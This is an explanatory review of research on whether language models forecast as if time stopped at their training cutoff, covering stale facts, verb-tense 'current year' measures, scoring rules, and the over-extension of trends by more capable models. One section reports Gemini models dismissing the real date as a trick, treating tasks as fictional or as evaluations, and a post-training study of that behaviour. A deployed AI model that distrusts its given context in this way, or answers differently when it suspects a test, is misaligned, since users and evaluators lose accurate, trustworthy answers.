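# Do language models forecast as if the world stays frozen at their training cutoff?

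## What it would mean to forecast a frozen world

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developer first trains it to predict a very large body of existing writing (pretraining), then adjusts it with examples and feedback until it works as an assistant (post-training). People increasingly ask these assistants for election odds, projections of case numbers, and advice on plans that depend on what next year will be like.

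A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Later events reach the model only if someone supplies them through a search tool, an attached document or a line in the prompt (the text that the model receives before it answers). When forecasting, the model could allow for the time since its cutoff, or it could answer as though the cutoff date were today and the world would stay the same. Whether language models do the latter is an empirical question, but the word "frozen" covers several different mistakes, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

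### From cutoff to use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, gives a cutoff of June 2026. The model's data therefore miss most of that summer's events, and people keep using the model after its release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff of April 30, 2026 and went on sale on September 8. AWS's page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives an end of life no earlier than September 8, 2027, so its last users will be asking about a world more than 16 months past its data. Claude Opus 3 has stayed around longer. Its data end in August 2023, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed it alongside Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026.

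Developers could keep training a finished model on new text. They seldom do because, as Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench*, the work is often impractical for large models and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new material damages knowledge or skills the model already had. Search tools and written notices supply some of the missing information. Willison (2026) reproduced one such notice from the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5. It covers Anthropic's suspension of access to two models on June 12, 2026 and their return on July 1, and adds that Claude has no other source for these events.

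The cutoff is also less sharp than a single date. For the same Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives July 2026 as the latest date of data collection, although the notice treats events of June as later than the cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic says the data run to July 2025 but the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. People keep writing about a month for years afterward, so text about the last months before a cutoff has had little time to accumulate. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted phrases of the form "In 2008" in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open model with a December 2023 cutoff. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls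 in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that published cutoffs are not fully reliable.

A model that lacks recent facts makes a forecasting error only when its answer doesn't allow for them. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model answered from American workplace standards, which have higher thresholds, and gave no sign that its information might be out of date. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's likely cutoff. A forecaster with the same data who added that regulators often tighten such limits would not have made a forecasting error.

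### Three errors under one word

An *outdated present* is the error of treating the time of the training data as "now", which ignores the time that has passed since. *Level persistence* is the assumption that a quantity or state of affairs will stay as it is, which forecasters also call the status-quo or no-change forecast. *Trend persistence* is the assumption that the current direction and rate of change will continue. An outdated present is a mistake about where a forecast starts, while level and trend persistence are assumptions about what happens after that.

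Language models sometimes answer as if the present were still the period covered by their training data. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes an early test in which Google's model, offline and with pretraining data only through 2024, responded to the correct date by alleging trickery. *ViAdminShift*, a Vietnamese benchmark by Phan and Nguyen (2026), isolates the error more carefully. Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on July 1, 2025, and at least 20 of the 67 models tested could report the reform. Asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding just a date to the question raised that share to as much as 100%. Missing information cannot explain the old answers, because these models could report the reform. Nor can beliefs about how provinces change, because the questions did not require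 a prediction. The old addresses may have biased the models toward the old provinces, but adding a date was enough to overcome that bias.

Level persistence can occur even when a model has the date right. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho et al., 2026) gave models the recent history of real American households, along with the economic conditions of the time, and asked what each household would do next. In one task, the models predicted the status of unemployed workers a month later. About half of the workers were still unemployed, but Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted continued unemployment for 94% to 100% of the whole group, and missed every worker who left the labour force.

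Some of that gap may come from the answer format. A forecaster who must name one outcome, and who thinks each worker is slightly more likely to stay unemployed than to do anything else, will name unemployment every time. The same models erred in the opposite direction on another task in the benchmark, predicting the probabilities that people assign to future events. They underestimated how often people repeat their previous answer, and none did better than the no-change forecast. A model's level persistence therefore seems to vary with the task.

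In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) describe an extreme case of trend persistence. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 price data from the Brazilian hyperinflation of 1985–1989 and asked for a forecast. The model's response included the caveat that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", but its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times higher than the eventual outcome. The model had the latest figures, so its picture of the present was not outdated. It also predicted enormous change, the opposite of level persistence.

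These errors can produce the same answer. A model that names last year's office-holder may have the wrong date, or it may have the right date but predict no turnover. To distinguish these errors, an experimenter has to vary the date and keep everything else fixed, or supply the current state of affairs and ask only about what comes next.

### What elapsed time should do to a forecast

Suppose that an office-holder has a 3% chance of leaving in any given month, and so a 97% chance of staying. The chance of staying for 18 months in a row is 0.97^18, or about 58%. Eighteen months after its cutoff, a model with no news at all should therefore put the chance that the office has changed hands at about 42%. A model that forecasts as if no time had passed would give 0%. To reach 42%, a model needs only the date and a base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable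 cases.

Suppose a user asks, at that same moment, whether the person in the training data will be out of office six months from now. The full calculation covers 24 months and gives 52%. A model with an outdated present but an accurate turnover rate counts only the six months ahead and gives 17%. A model with the right date and complete level persistence gives 0%. If the user adds a line naming today's incumbent, 17% becomes the correct chance that this person leaves within six months, so the line corrects the error caused by the outdated present. A model with complete level persistence still gives 0%.

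The constant 3% is a simplification. Departures cluster around elections and term limits, so a forecaster with the electoral calendar would raise or lower the figure.

### Stationarity and regime change

Keeping the 3% constant assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. The state of a stationary process can still change, so the office in the example changes hands repeatedly, but at a constant rate.

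The same distinction holds for numbers. In a textbook model of a fluctuating series, the next value equals the long-run average, plus a fraction ρ of the current gap from that average, plus a random shock. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the series is stationary and gaps tend to close. With ρ at 0.5, for example, a value 20 points above average should be about 5 points above it two steps later. If ρ equals 1, the series has no tendency to return to an average and can drift any distance, so the best forecast is the latest value. The no-change forecast is therefore right for a process that is not stationary, even though it sounds like an assumption that the world is stable.

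This also lets us measure level persistence, as the ρ implied by a forecaster's answers. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) measured it in language models, using questions that Afrouzi and colleagues had earlier put to people. In the first of three experiments, the forecasts of large, advanced models implied a ρ close to the true one. Forecasts from smaller models, like those from the human participants, implied a ρ that was too high, especially when the true ρ was low. The bias toward the latest value therefore seems to be a weakness of smaller models, at least on clean artificial series.

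A regime change is a break after which a process follows different rules. An epidemic grows while each patient infects more than one other person, and shrinks once immunity or public-health measures push that number below one. A hyperinflation can end in a currency reform. Trend persistence treats the growth rate as stationary, so it forecasts well until the break and very badly afterward.

How surprising a break should be depends on how far back the forecaster looks. Merrill and colleagues used American measles counts from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The turn from rising to falling cases breaks with the preceding weeks of a single season, but it is ordinary across 35 seasons. A regime change can therefore have a base rate even when its date is unpredictable.

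### What the usual scores register

The standard score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given for question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

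Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions of the form "will this change by the end of the year?", and 10 of the changes occur. One forecaster always answers 10%, the true rate. The other strongly favors the status quo and always answers 2%.

| Answer to every question | Score on the 10 changes | Score on the other 90 | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
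| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.0964 |

The status-quo forecaster understates the chance of change by a factor of five, which adds 0.0064 to its average score. If changes make up a share b of the questions and the forecaster always answers q, the average score is b(1 − b) + (q − b)². Anyone who gives the same answer to every question scores at least b(1 − b), which is 0.09 here. The bias adds only (q − b)², which is small because the gap of eight percentage points is squared.

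Luck can easily hide a difference of that size. If only five changes had occurred, the forecaster who said 10% would have scored 0.0500 and the biased one who said 2% would have scored better, at 0.0484. Yet the bias can matter a great deal to someone acting on the forecast. If the risk of a change is 10%, insurance against it is a good buy at 5% of the possible loss, but someone who trusted the 2% forecast would think it overpriced.

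Splitting the questions by outcome, as in the table, makes the bias visible. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they scored changed and unchanged survey answers separately. Both scores are needed, because a score on the changes alone would reward a forecaster who always predicts change.

Forecasts of quantities need a different rule. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes the whole range of values that a forecaster considers possible and compares it with the value that occurred:

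CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

F(z) is the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of z or less. H(z) is 0 when z is below the actual outcome y, and 1 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores for the yes-or-no question "Will the outcome be z or less?" over every threshold z, and again lower is better. When a forecaster names a single number with certainty, CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

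Suppose a town records 100 cases of a disease after one forecaster predicted exactly 120 and another exactly 1,000. On the question "will there be more than 50 cases?" both earn a perfect Brier score of 0, but their CRPS values are 20 and 900. Merrill and colleagues found the same split between the two scores when they compared models' accuracy with their general capability in a simulated strategy game. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (rank correlation +0.45) but worse on numerical questions about the same game worlds, at the longest horizon and scored by CRPS (−0.42). The question format does not explain the difference, because more capable models again did better when the researchers computed Brier scores from the numerical forecasts themselves, for the quantities prone to decline.

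CRPS is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, so a few explosive series can dominate an average score unless the researcher rescales them, as Merrill and colleagues did for hyperinflation.

### Three views of the problem

One view is that models treat their training cutoff as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for example, found that the year implied by a model's choice of verb tense is close to the cutoff and barely moves when the prompt states a different date. A rival view is that models extend trends too far, so the danger is that they predict too much change of the wrong kind. A third view is that favoring the status quo is sound forecasting, because most things do not change from one month to the next. Its defenders can point to tournament results and to economists' long use of the no-change forecast as a benchmark.

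These views differ on whether forecasts become less accurate as more time passes after the training cutoff, and on whether telling the model the date and giving it recent news corrects them. They also differ on whether models give breaks with the past as much probability as base rates warrant, and on whether any bias in the forecasts also affects the models' advice and plans.

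## The view that models live at their training cutoff

One argument for this view is that pretraining teaches a model to predict text written entirely before its cutoff. When that text mentions "this year" or "the current president", the year and the president are also from before the cutoff. Training therefore gives a model little reason to place the present any later. Supporters of the view can also point to outdated answers to factual questions, the verb tenses that models use, models that reject the correct date, and the fact that models predict text less well the later it appeared. If the view is right, forecasts should suffer too.

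### Answers that used to be correct

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence in *Set the Clock* (2024). They had GPT-4 write questions from Wikipedia tables and kept 20,148 whose correct answer took at least five different values over the years 2000 to 2023. They then compared each model's answers with the correct answers for each of those years, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives credit for words the two answers share.

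Llama 2, a Meta model trained on data up to September 2022, gave answers that best matched the correct ones for 2019. Its largest version scored only 17.2 against the answers for 2022, but 55.9 when the researchers compared each answer with whichever year fitted it best. The model often gave an answer that had once been right, but seldom the latest one.

The model's training data included some of the newer answers. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, choosing questions that it could already answer correctly at least some of the time. On new questions, its score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9, a relative gain of 62%. Its best-fitting-year score barely changed, from 55.9 to 55.4, so the model had not learned many new facts. It seems to have changed which of several stored answers it gave. Fine-tuning on answers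 from randomly chosen years did not produce this shift toward the present.

Prompting worked almost as well and took much less compute. When the researchers added the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five worked examples to each question, the score reached 27.4. Llama 2 gave outdated answers by default but could do better when the prompt named a year.

Newer models are better at giving current answers by default. *Set the Clock* tested models from 2023 and earlier, whereas *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. These eight models generally gave up-to-date answers. They were worse at saying when those answers had become true, and their scores on the Wikipedia questions fell by 21.7% on average when the dates also had to be correct.

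Outdated text in the prompt can also easily override a model's newer knowledge. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions from an older test, with and without the passage that accompanied each question. Models that knew the newer fact often reverted to the older one in their answers when given an outdated passage.

### Why older text outweighs newer text

Zhao and colleagues suspected that training data contain too little text about the most recent facts. People keep writing about each year after it ends, so text collected up to 2022 includes three years of later writing about 2019 but almost none about 2022.

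Old pages also stay online after the facts on them have changed. Suppose one official served from January 2014 to December 2021, a successor took over in January 2022, and writers name the current official equally often every month. By the end of September 2022, there are 96 months of text naming the first official and nine months naming the successor, so about 9% of the mentions are of the successor. A model that reproduced these proportions would usually name the former official.

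The way developers collect web pages adds to the imbalance. C4, a widely used set of web text, comes from a single crawl in April 2019. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated the age of its pages from when the Internet Archive first recorded them. About 92% dated from 2011 to 2019, and a noticeable share of the rest was 10 to 20 years old.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and checked which month's versions each model predicted best. They called that month the model's effective cutoff. RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, was best at predicting versions from 2019.

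Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons why several old versions of an article can survive beside the latest one. New crawls of the web pick up many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. The developers of one dataset had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the data still contained Wikipedia text that other sites had copied.

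This lag does not always occur. Three models were trained on a dataset that included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and their effective cutoff for Wikipedia matched that date. How far a model's facts trail its cutoff depends on the mix of training data, so saying that a model "lives at its cutoff" is about right for some models but overstates how recent others' knowledge is.

### Two notions of the current year

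Estimates based on verb tense are much closer to the cutoff. In their August 2026 study, van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the sentence opening "In {year} there" and recorded the probability of each possible next word. A model should favor "was" or "were" after "In 1960 there", and "is", "are" or "will" when the year is in the future. The researchers defined the *associative year* as the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms.

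They measured it in 13 base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training. On average, the associative year was 0.85 years from the cutoff. It fell in the cutoff year for four models, one or two years early for eight, and a year late for one. For the same models, the effective cutoffs from Cheng and colleagues' method were off by an average of 2.71 years.

The researchers also asked for the year directly, with prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" They called the average answer to ten such prompts the *declarative year*. They followed both measures through the training of OLMo 2, which let them see where each one comes from.

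The associative year comes from pretraining. In the smaller OLMo 2 model, it was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. The researchers also counted how often each verb form follows "In {year} there" in samples of the training text. The year implied by these counts also rose, from 2020 to 2024. The model's choice of tense thus largely follows the word patterns in its data.

The declarative year comes from post-training. At the end of pretraining, the same model's answers averaged 2011 and varied with the wording, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without any example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added a fixed number to all the years in the examples, its answer moved by almost exactly that number.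 Fine-tuning seems to make the model give one consistent year, and the years in the examples help determine which.

Experiments on the model's internal activity also separate the two notions. The researchers ran the larger OLMo 2 model on two prompts with different years, then copied one small component of the activity at the year from one run into the other. The model's choice of tense changed to fit the copied year. Copying a randomly chosen component had no such effect.

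Switching off parts of the model's computation showed which parts mattered for answering the direct question. These parts varied with the question's wording, and the most influential position was often the first word, even when that word had nothing to do with time. So the model does not appear to store one value for "today" and use it for both tasks.

### Attempts to move the year

If the two notions are separate, correcting one may not change the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by adding "The current year is" and one of 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. For a small OLMo 2 model whose fine-tuning data included such lines, the declared year was exactly right for 94.6% of the targets, but the associative year matched only 1.7% of them. If the prompt gave the year as 2041, the model would output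 2041 when asked for the year but still use verb tenses as if it were 2024.

They also tried changing the model itself, both by the fine-tuning on shifted years described above and by weight editing, which alters a few of the model's internal numbers to change a specific association. The table shows the associative year each method produced.

| Target year | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Weight editing aimed at verb tense |
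|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

Fine-tuning came within a year of the 2041 target in one of eight models. Weight editing brought the year implied by verb tense within six years of the target every time, but the edited models still stated that the year was 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year changed it but left the year implied by verb tense near 2022, and no method moved both.

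This is the best evidence that a model can state the right date while part of its behavior stays at the cutoff. But the 1.7% match rate overstates the problem for forecasting. In these tests the associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so every match must have involved a target in that range. Since 1.7% of the 351 target years is about six, the prompt produced a match for about half of the 12 targets in the range. A model that ignored the prompt and always gave the same year would have matched one. Most of the failures came from distant target years such as 1900 or 2250, whereas a forecaster usually needs to move only a year or two past the cutoff.

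Results for other models vary widely. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated the right year every time, but the larger model's verb tenses matched the target in 53.3% of cases and the smaller model's in only 1.1%. Size does not explain the pattern, since the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 did better than the 27-billion-parameter version.

### Gemini and the news from the future

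The most vivid examples of a model treating a past date as the present are anecdotes posted by users of Google's Gemini models. They cannot show how common the behavior is, because people post strange conversations rather than ordinary ones.

The best-known example is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's offline test of Gemini 3, in which the model claimed it was being tricked about the date. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model accepted the date once it could look it up, and wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

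Other users found that supplying the date was not enough to fix the problem. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from November 2025, describes a request for Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the model's reasoning described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date" and expressed doubt that GPT-5 was a real model.

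*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports similar reasoning in 2026. When asked for the most surprising events of the year so far, the model considered whether "2026" was a fictional setting or a request for predictions. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, but it reasoned at length about the supposed hypothetical.

The behavior predates Gemini 3. In April 2025, a user reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that Gemini 2.5 had attributed 2025 dates to a faulty computer clock. In January 2026, according to *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a Gemini model treated the 2026 dates in a log file as a bug.

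*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, a June 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, measures the problem and looks for its cause. The researchers used 800 prompts that asked models to summarize documents dated 2026, and counted how often a model expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year really was 2026. Gemini 3 Flash did so, but OLMo 3 did not.

The team then took the version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the example responses. The doubts about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the team used the responses that OLMo's developers had used. Responses from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave a similar result to the OLMo responses.

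In 734 of the 10,000 cases, the Gemini or OLMo response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses to just those prompts was enough to produce the doubts, and using OLMo's was enough to remove them. Deleting the prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that the model also learned the doubts from less obvious examples.

These results count against the simplest form of the view. All the fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3 Flash had the same pretraining, and therefore the same cutoff, but only some disputed the date. A past cutoff may be necessary for this mistake, but it isn't sufficient. Much depends on whether the post-training examples show a model accepting that time has passed.

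Somewhat newer models still make the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed doubts about the date more often than the models trained on its responses. In a single informal test, a reader of the Google DeepMind post found that Gemma 4 also expressed some disbelief about the date, though not much more than Qwen3.5. It is still unclear whether Google's latest models behave this way.

### From verb tense to forecasts

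Some evidence in the same study counts against the view that a stale verb tense shows a model's forecasts are stale. The argument for that view would be that the associative year is the one the model actually treats as the present, whatever year it states when asked, and that its forecasts start from there.

Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics and the most recent winner of a Nobel Prize. If the associative year set the starting point for such answers, they should have been current as of about 2023. The base models gave the current answer to only 4% of the prompts, an older answer to 81%, and an invented one to 15%. A model can therefore have an accurate associative year and badly outdated facts. After fine-tuning, the models refused to answer 54% of the prompts, and their other answers were closer to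 the cutoff.

The tense association also fails when a prompt names an event instead of a year. The models mostly chose the past tense for every event tested. They did so even after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", although those games took place in 2026, after their cutoff. The models had learned which tense goes with which number, which is not the same as a general sense of what has already happened.

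Stating a year in the prompt can change a model's factual answers. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. The study used four open models and kept only facts that a model answered correctly for at least two years that have different answers, so it shows how models succeed but doesn't measure how often they do.

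The researchers ran each model on two prompts that differed only in the year, and copied the internal activity at the last word of the subject (here "Ronaldo") from one run into the other. This raised the score of the answer that was right for the copied year and lowered the score of the other answer. A general adjustment for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The year's influence on a fact therefore seems mostly specific to the subject, so changing a model's general sense of the year might change few factual answers.

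One of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, was also among the 13 in the study of verb tense, where its associative year was 2022. It could still answer as of 2010 or 2020 when the sentence named the year. This is an easier task than forecasting. The test used only years from 2010 to 2020, well inside the model's training data, and each year appeared in the same sentence as the fact. A forecaster has to apply a date from the system prompt to a question that may not mention one, and work out what could have changed since the data ended.

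Van Adrichem and colleagues did not ask for any forecasts, so they did not test whether changing a model's associative year changes its forecasts. A researcher could test this by using their weight edits to move the associative year from 2023 to 2029, leaving the declarative year alone, and then asking how likely it is that the office-holder with a 3% monthly chance of leaving has been replaced. If the edit raised the model's answer, the associative year would matter for forecasting. If the answer stayed the same, the associative year would look more like a habit of grammar.

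There is some reason to expect the second result from models that reason in writing before they answer, because they can read the date in the prompt, subtract their training cutoff, and apply a turnover rate to the difference. None of those steps depends on whether "was" or "is" is more likely to follow "In 2025 there". A model that answers immediately or isn't given the date has to rely more on its defaults, and the evidence that models assume an outdated present is strongest for those defaults.

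## The view that models carry trends too far

A model can have the right date and the latest figures and still forecast badly because it expects current growth to continue. In May 2026, Merrill and colleagues reported that more capable language models make this error more severely. They gave models recent data on growing quantities, so outdated information could not explain the results. The more capable models forecast better at short horizons but worse at long ones, by which time growth had often stopped or reversed. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" for tasks on which more capable models do worse.

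### Forecasting a strategy game

The main test uses FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, raise money, discover technologies and fight wars. The game's own software plays every side. The researchers pause each game at turn 60, give a language model a written report on it and ask about later turns. They then let the game continue to find the answers. Because they generate the games themselves, the outcomes cannot be in any model's training data.

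In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) give models reports of about 300 lines. Each report lists every civilization's money, territory, population, cities and technologies at turn 60, their values every five turns before that, and a log of events. The questions cover seven horizons, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. Nine models made almost no mistakes when the researchers asked them about turn 60 itself, so misreading the reports is unlikely to explain their forecasting errors.

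For each quantity, a model gives the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. The outcome should exceed the 90th percentile only 10% of the time. The researchers calculate CRPS, the score for numerical forecasts, from these percentiles.

One of the sample reports shows why long horizons are hard. The treasury of a civilization named Afghani grew from 104 gold at turn 30 to 279 at turn 60. By turn 270, it would hold about 1,500 gold if it gained the same amount every 30 turns, but about 279,000 if it kept multiplying at the same rate. A forecaster also has to allow for a fall, because in 91% of the games the treasury ended more than 40% below its peak.

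Merrill and colleagues ranked 28 models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and compared this ranking with the models' forecasting accuracy. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that a more capable model always forecasts better, and −1 would mean that it always forecasts worse. The correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns ahead and −0.42 at 210 turns ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation at 210 turns is −0.72 to −0.02, which barely excludes zero.

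The reversal depended on whether a quantity could fall. Treasuries, territory, population and the number of cities often fall in these games, and all four had negative correlations at the longest horizon. Only the treasury's, at −0.46, was statistically significant on its own. The number of technologies, which cannot fall, and a civilization's overall score, which seldom falls for long, both had small positive correlations.

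Differences between companies do not seem to explain the result. Among ten OpenAI models, the correlation for the four quantities prone to decline was −0.80 at the longest horizons.

### Exponential growth that breaks

A strategy game is too complex to show which part of it causes the problem, so the researchers turned to simpler series. They simulated 50 epidemics with the standard SIR model, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. New infections grow roughly exponentially until a public-health intervention reduces transmission, at some point between day 70 and day 149. The researchers gave the language models the first 60 days as unlabeled numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy.

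The researchers then made series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. For these series the correlation was +0.61, so more capable models forecast better. The correlation was also positive when the drop was permanent. A sudden drop alone is therefore not enough to produce inverse scaling.

Merrill and colleagues conclude that the cause is accelerating growth combined with a break. More capable models are better at detecting exponential growth, and they extend it more aggressively. Extending an exponential curve for too long can produce an enormous error, compared with a moderate one for a straight line.

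They did not test uninterrupted exponential growth, where the same tendency would presumably help. The first 60 days also contained no sign of the coming intervention. A good forecaster could not have predicted its date from those numbers, but could have allowed for the possibility that growth would stop.

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability, so the researchers ran a more controlled comparison using Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They tested each size before and after post-training. For each of 100 simulated epidemics, they gave each model only a list of past values and had it continue the list ten times. The table gives the average CRPS 210 days ahead, excluding the most extreme series at both ends.

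| Llama 3.1 | Before post-training | After post-training | Series on which post-training made the score at least 10 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 3,100 | 1.1 million | 41% |
| 405 billion parameters | 67,000 | 36 quadrillion | 63% |

Greater size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the forecasts were worst with both. Many of the forecasts were physically impossible because the simulated populations had at most a million people. On the straight-line series without a crash, all four models had average scores between 5.8 and 7.3.

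Even these trimmed averages depend heavily on the worst series. Post-training raised the smaller model's median score only from 190 to 230, but it raised the larger model's from 680 to 23,000. It mainly produced more extreme failures in the smaller model, while in the larger one it also made the typical forecast worse.

The comparison cannot show which part of post-training is responsible, because Meta's process combines instruction training, human feedback and safety training. Continuing a bare list of numbers is also an unusual task for a model trained to hold conversations.

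### Real epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in four sets of real data. The table compares these with the simulated epidemics. Its last column shows how the correlation changed when the prompt also identified what the numbers measured.

| Data | Number of series | Longest horizon | Correlation with unlabeled numbers | Change when the prompt named the subject |
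|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | 50 | 210 days | −0.62 | +0.24 |
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 210 days | −0.54 | +0.88 |
| US house prices | 19 metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 | +0.86 |
| Hyperinflation | 12 episodes | 48 months | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| US measles cases | 1,339 state-seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 | +0.36 |

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they already knew that each growth trend had broken. The house-price histories, for example, end in December 2005, shortly before the crash. Such cases can show that a model fails when a trend breaks, but not how often it would fail this way in ordinary forecasts.

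The measles data are better evidence on that point, because the researchers included every season from 1928 to 1962 in which a state had enough data. Models saw 12 weeks of case counts from early in a season. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead, reached zero at about eight weeks, and was clearly negative at 16 and 20 weeks.

Influenza did not show the reversal. The correlation was +0.14 in modern surveillance data and +0.22 in historical data, and neither differed significantly from zero. The researchers had specified in advance that the effect should require accelerating growth and a possible break. Influenza grows less explosively than measles, so the result fits their explanation, but the historical test included only seven models.

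Naming the subject sometimes helped greatly. When the prompt gave the country and starting date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39, so more capable models tended to forecast better rather than worse. A vaguer hint, that "the current trend may or may not continue", reduced the problem for house prices but did little for COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

Even naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, and a lack of knowledge does not explain this result. When the researchers asked four models what had been happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, the models identified the inflationary crisis in 46 of 48 answers.

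Claude Opus 4.6's forecast for Brazil, described earlier, shows the same gap between knowing that a trend can break and giving the break enough weight. The response mentioned currency reform but followed the trend anyway. A single response cannot establish how often this happens, but the unchanged correlation suggests that the problem extends beyond Brazil.

### How a few extreme forecasts decide the score

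Most of the loss of accuracy comes from the 90th percentile. In the game, for the four quantities prone to decline, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of this percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. The correlation for the 10th percentile barely changed. More capable models raised the top of the range much more than the bottom. This made their ranges wider, so their forecasts were not simply too narrow.

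Carrying a trend too far upward can badly worsen a forecast's score under CRPS, which is built from a penalty on each percentile. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. If 1,000 cases occur, a 90th percentile of 500 incurs a penalty of 450, and one of a million incurs 99,900. Because case counts cannot be negative, the penalty for a forecast that is too low can never exceed 900 here. The penalty for a forecast that is too high has no limit, so one explosive forecast can outweigh more than a hundred low ones.

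Brier scores don't show this damage because the penalty on a yes-or-no question cannot exceed 1. To check whether the choice of threshold mattered, Merrill and colleagues converted the measles forecasts into answers to nine such questions, with thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual case counts. Sixteen weeks ahead, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds, with correlations from +0.28 to +0.55. On the same forecasts, more capable models had worse CRPS, with a correlation of −0.40. Even the highest threshold was too low to detect forecasts far above any actual case count.

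Most of the measles forecasts, however, erred in the opposite direction, predicting too little spread. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have. More capable models set this percentile too low less often, but their average scores were worse.

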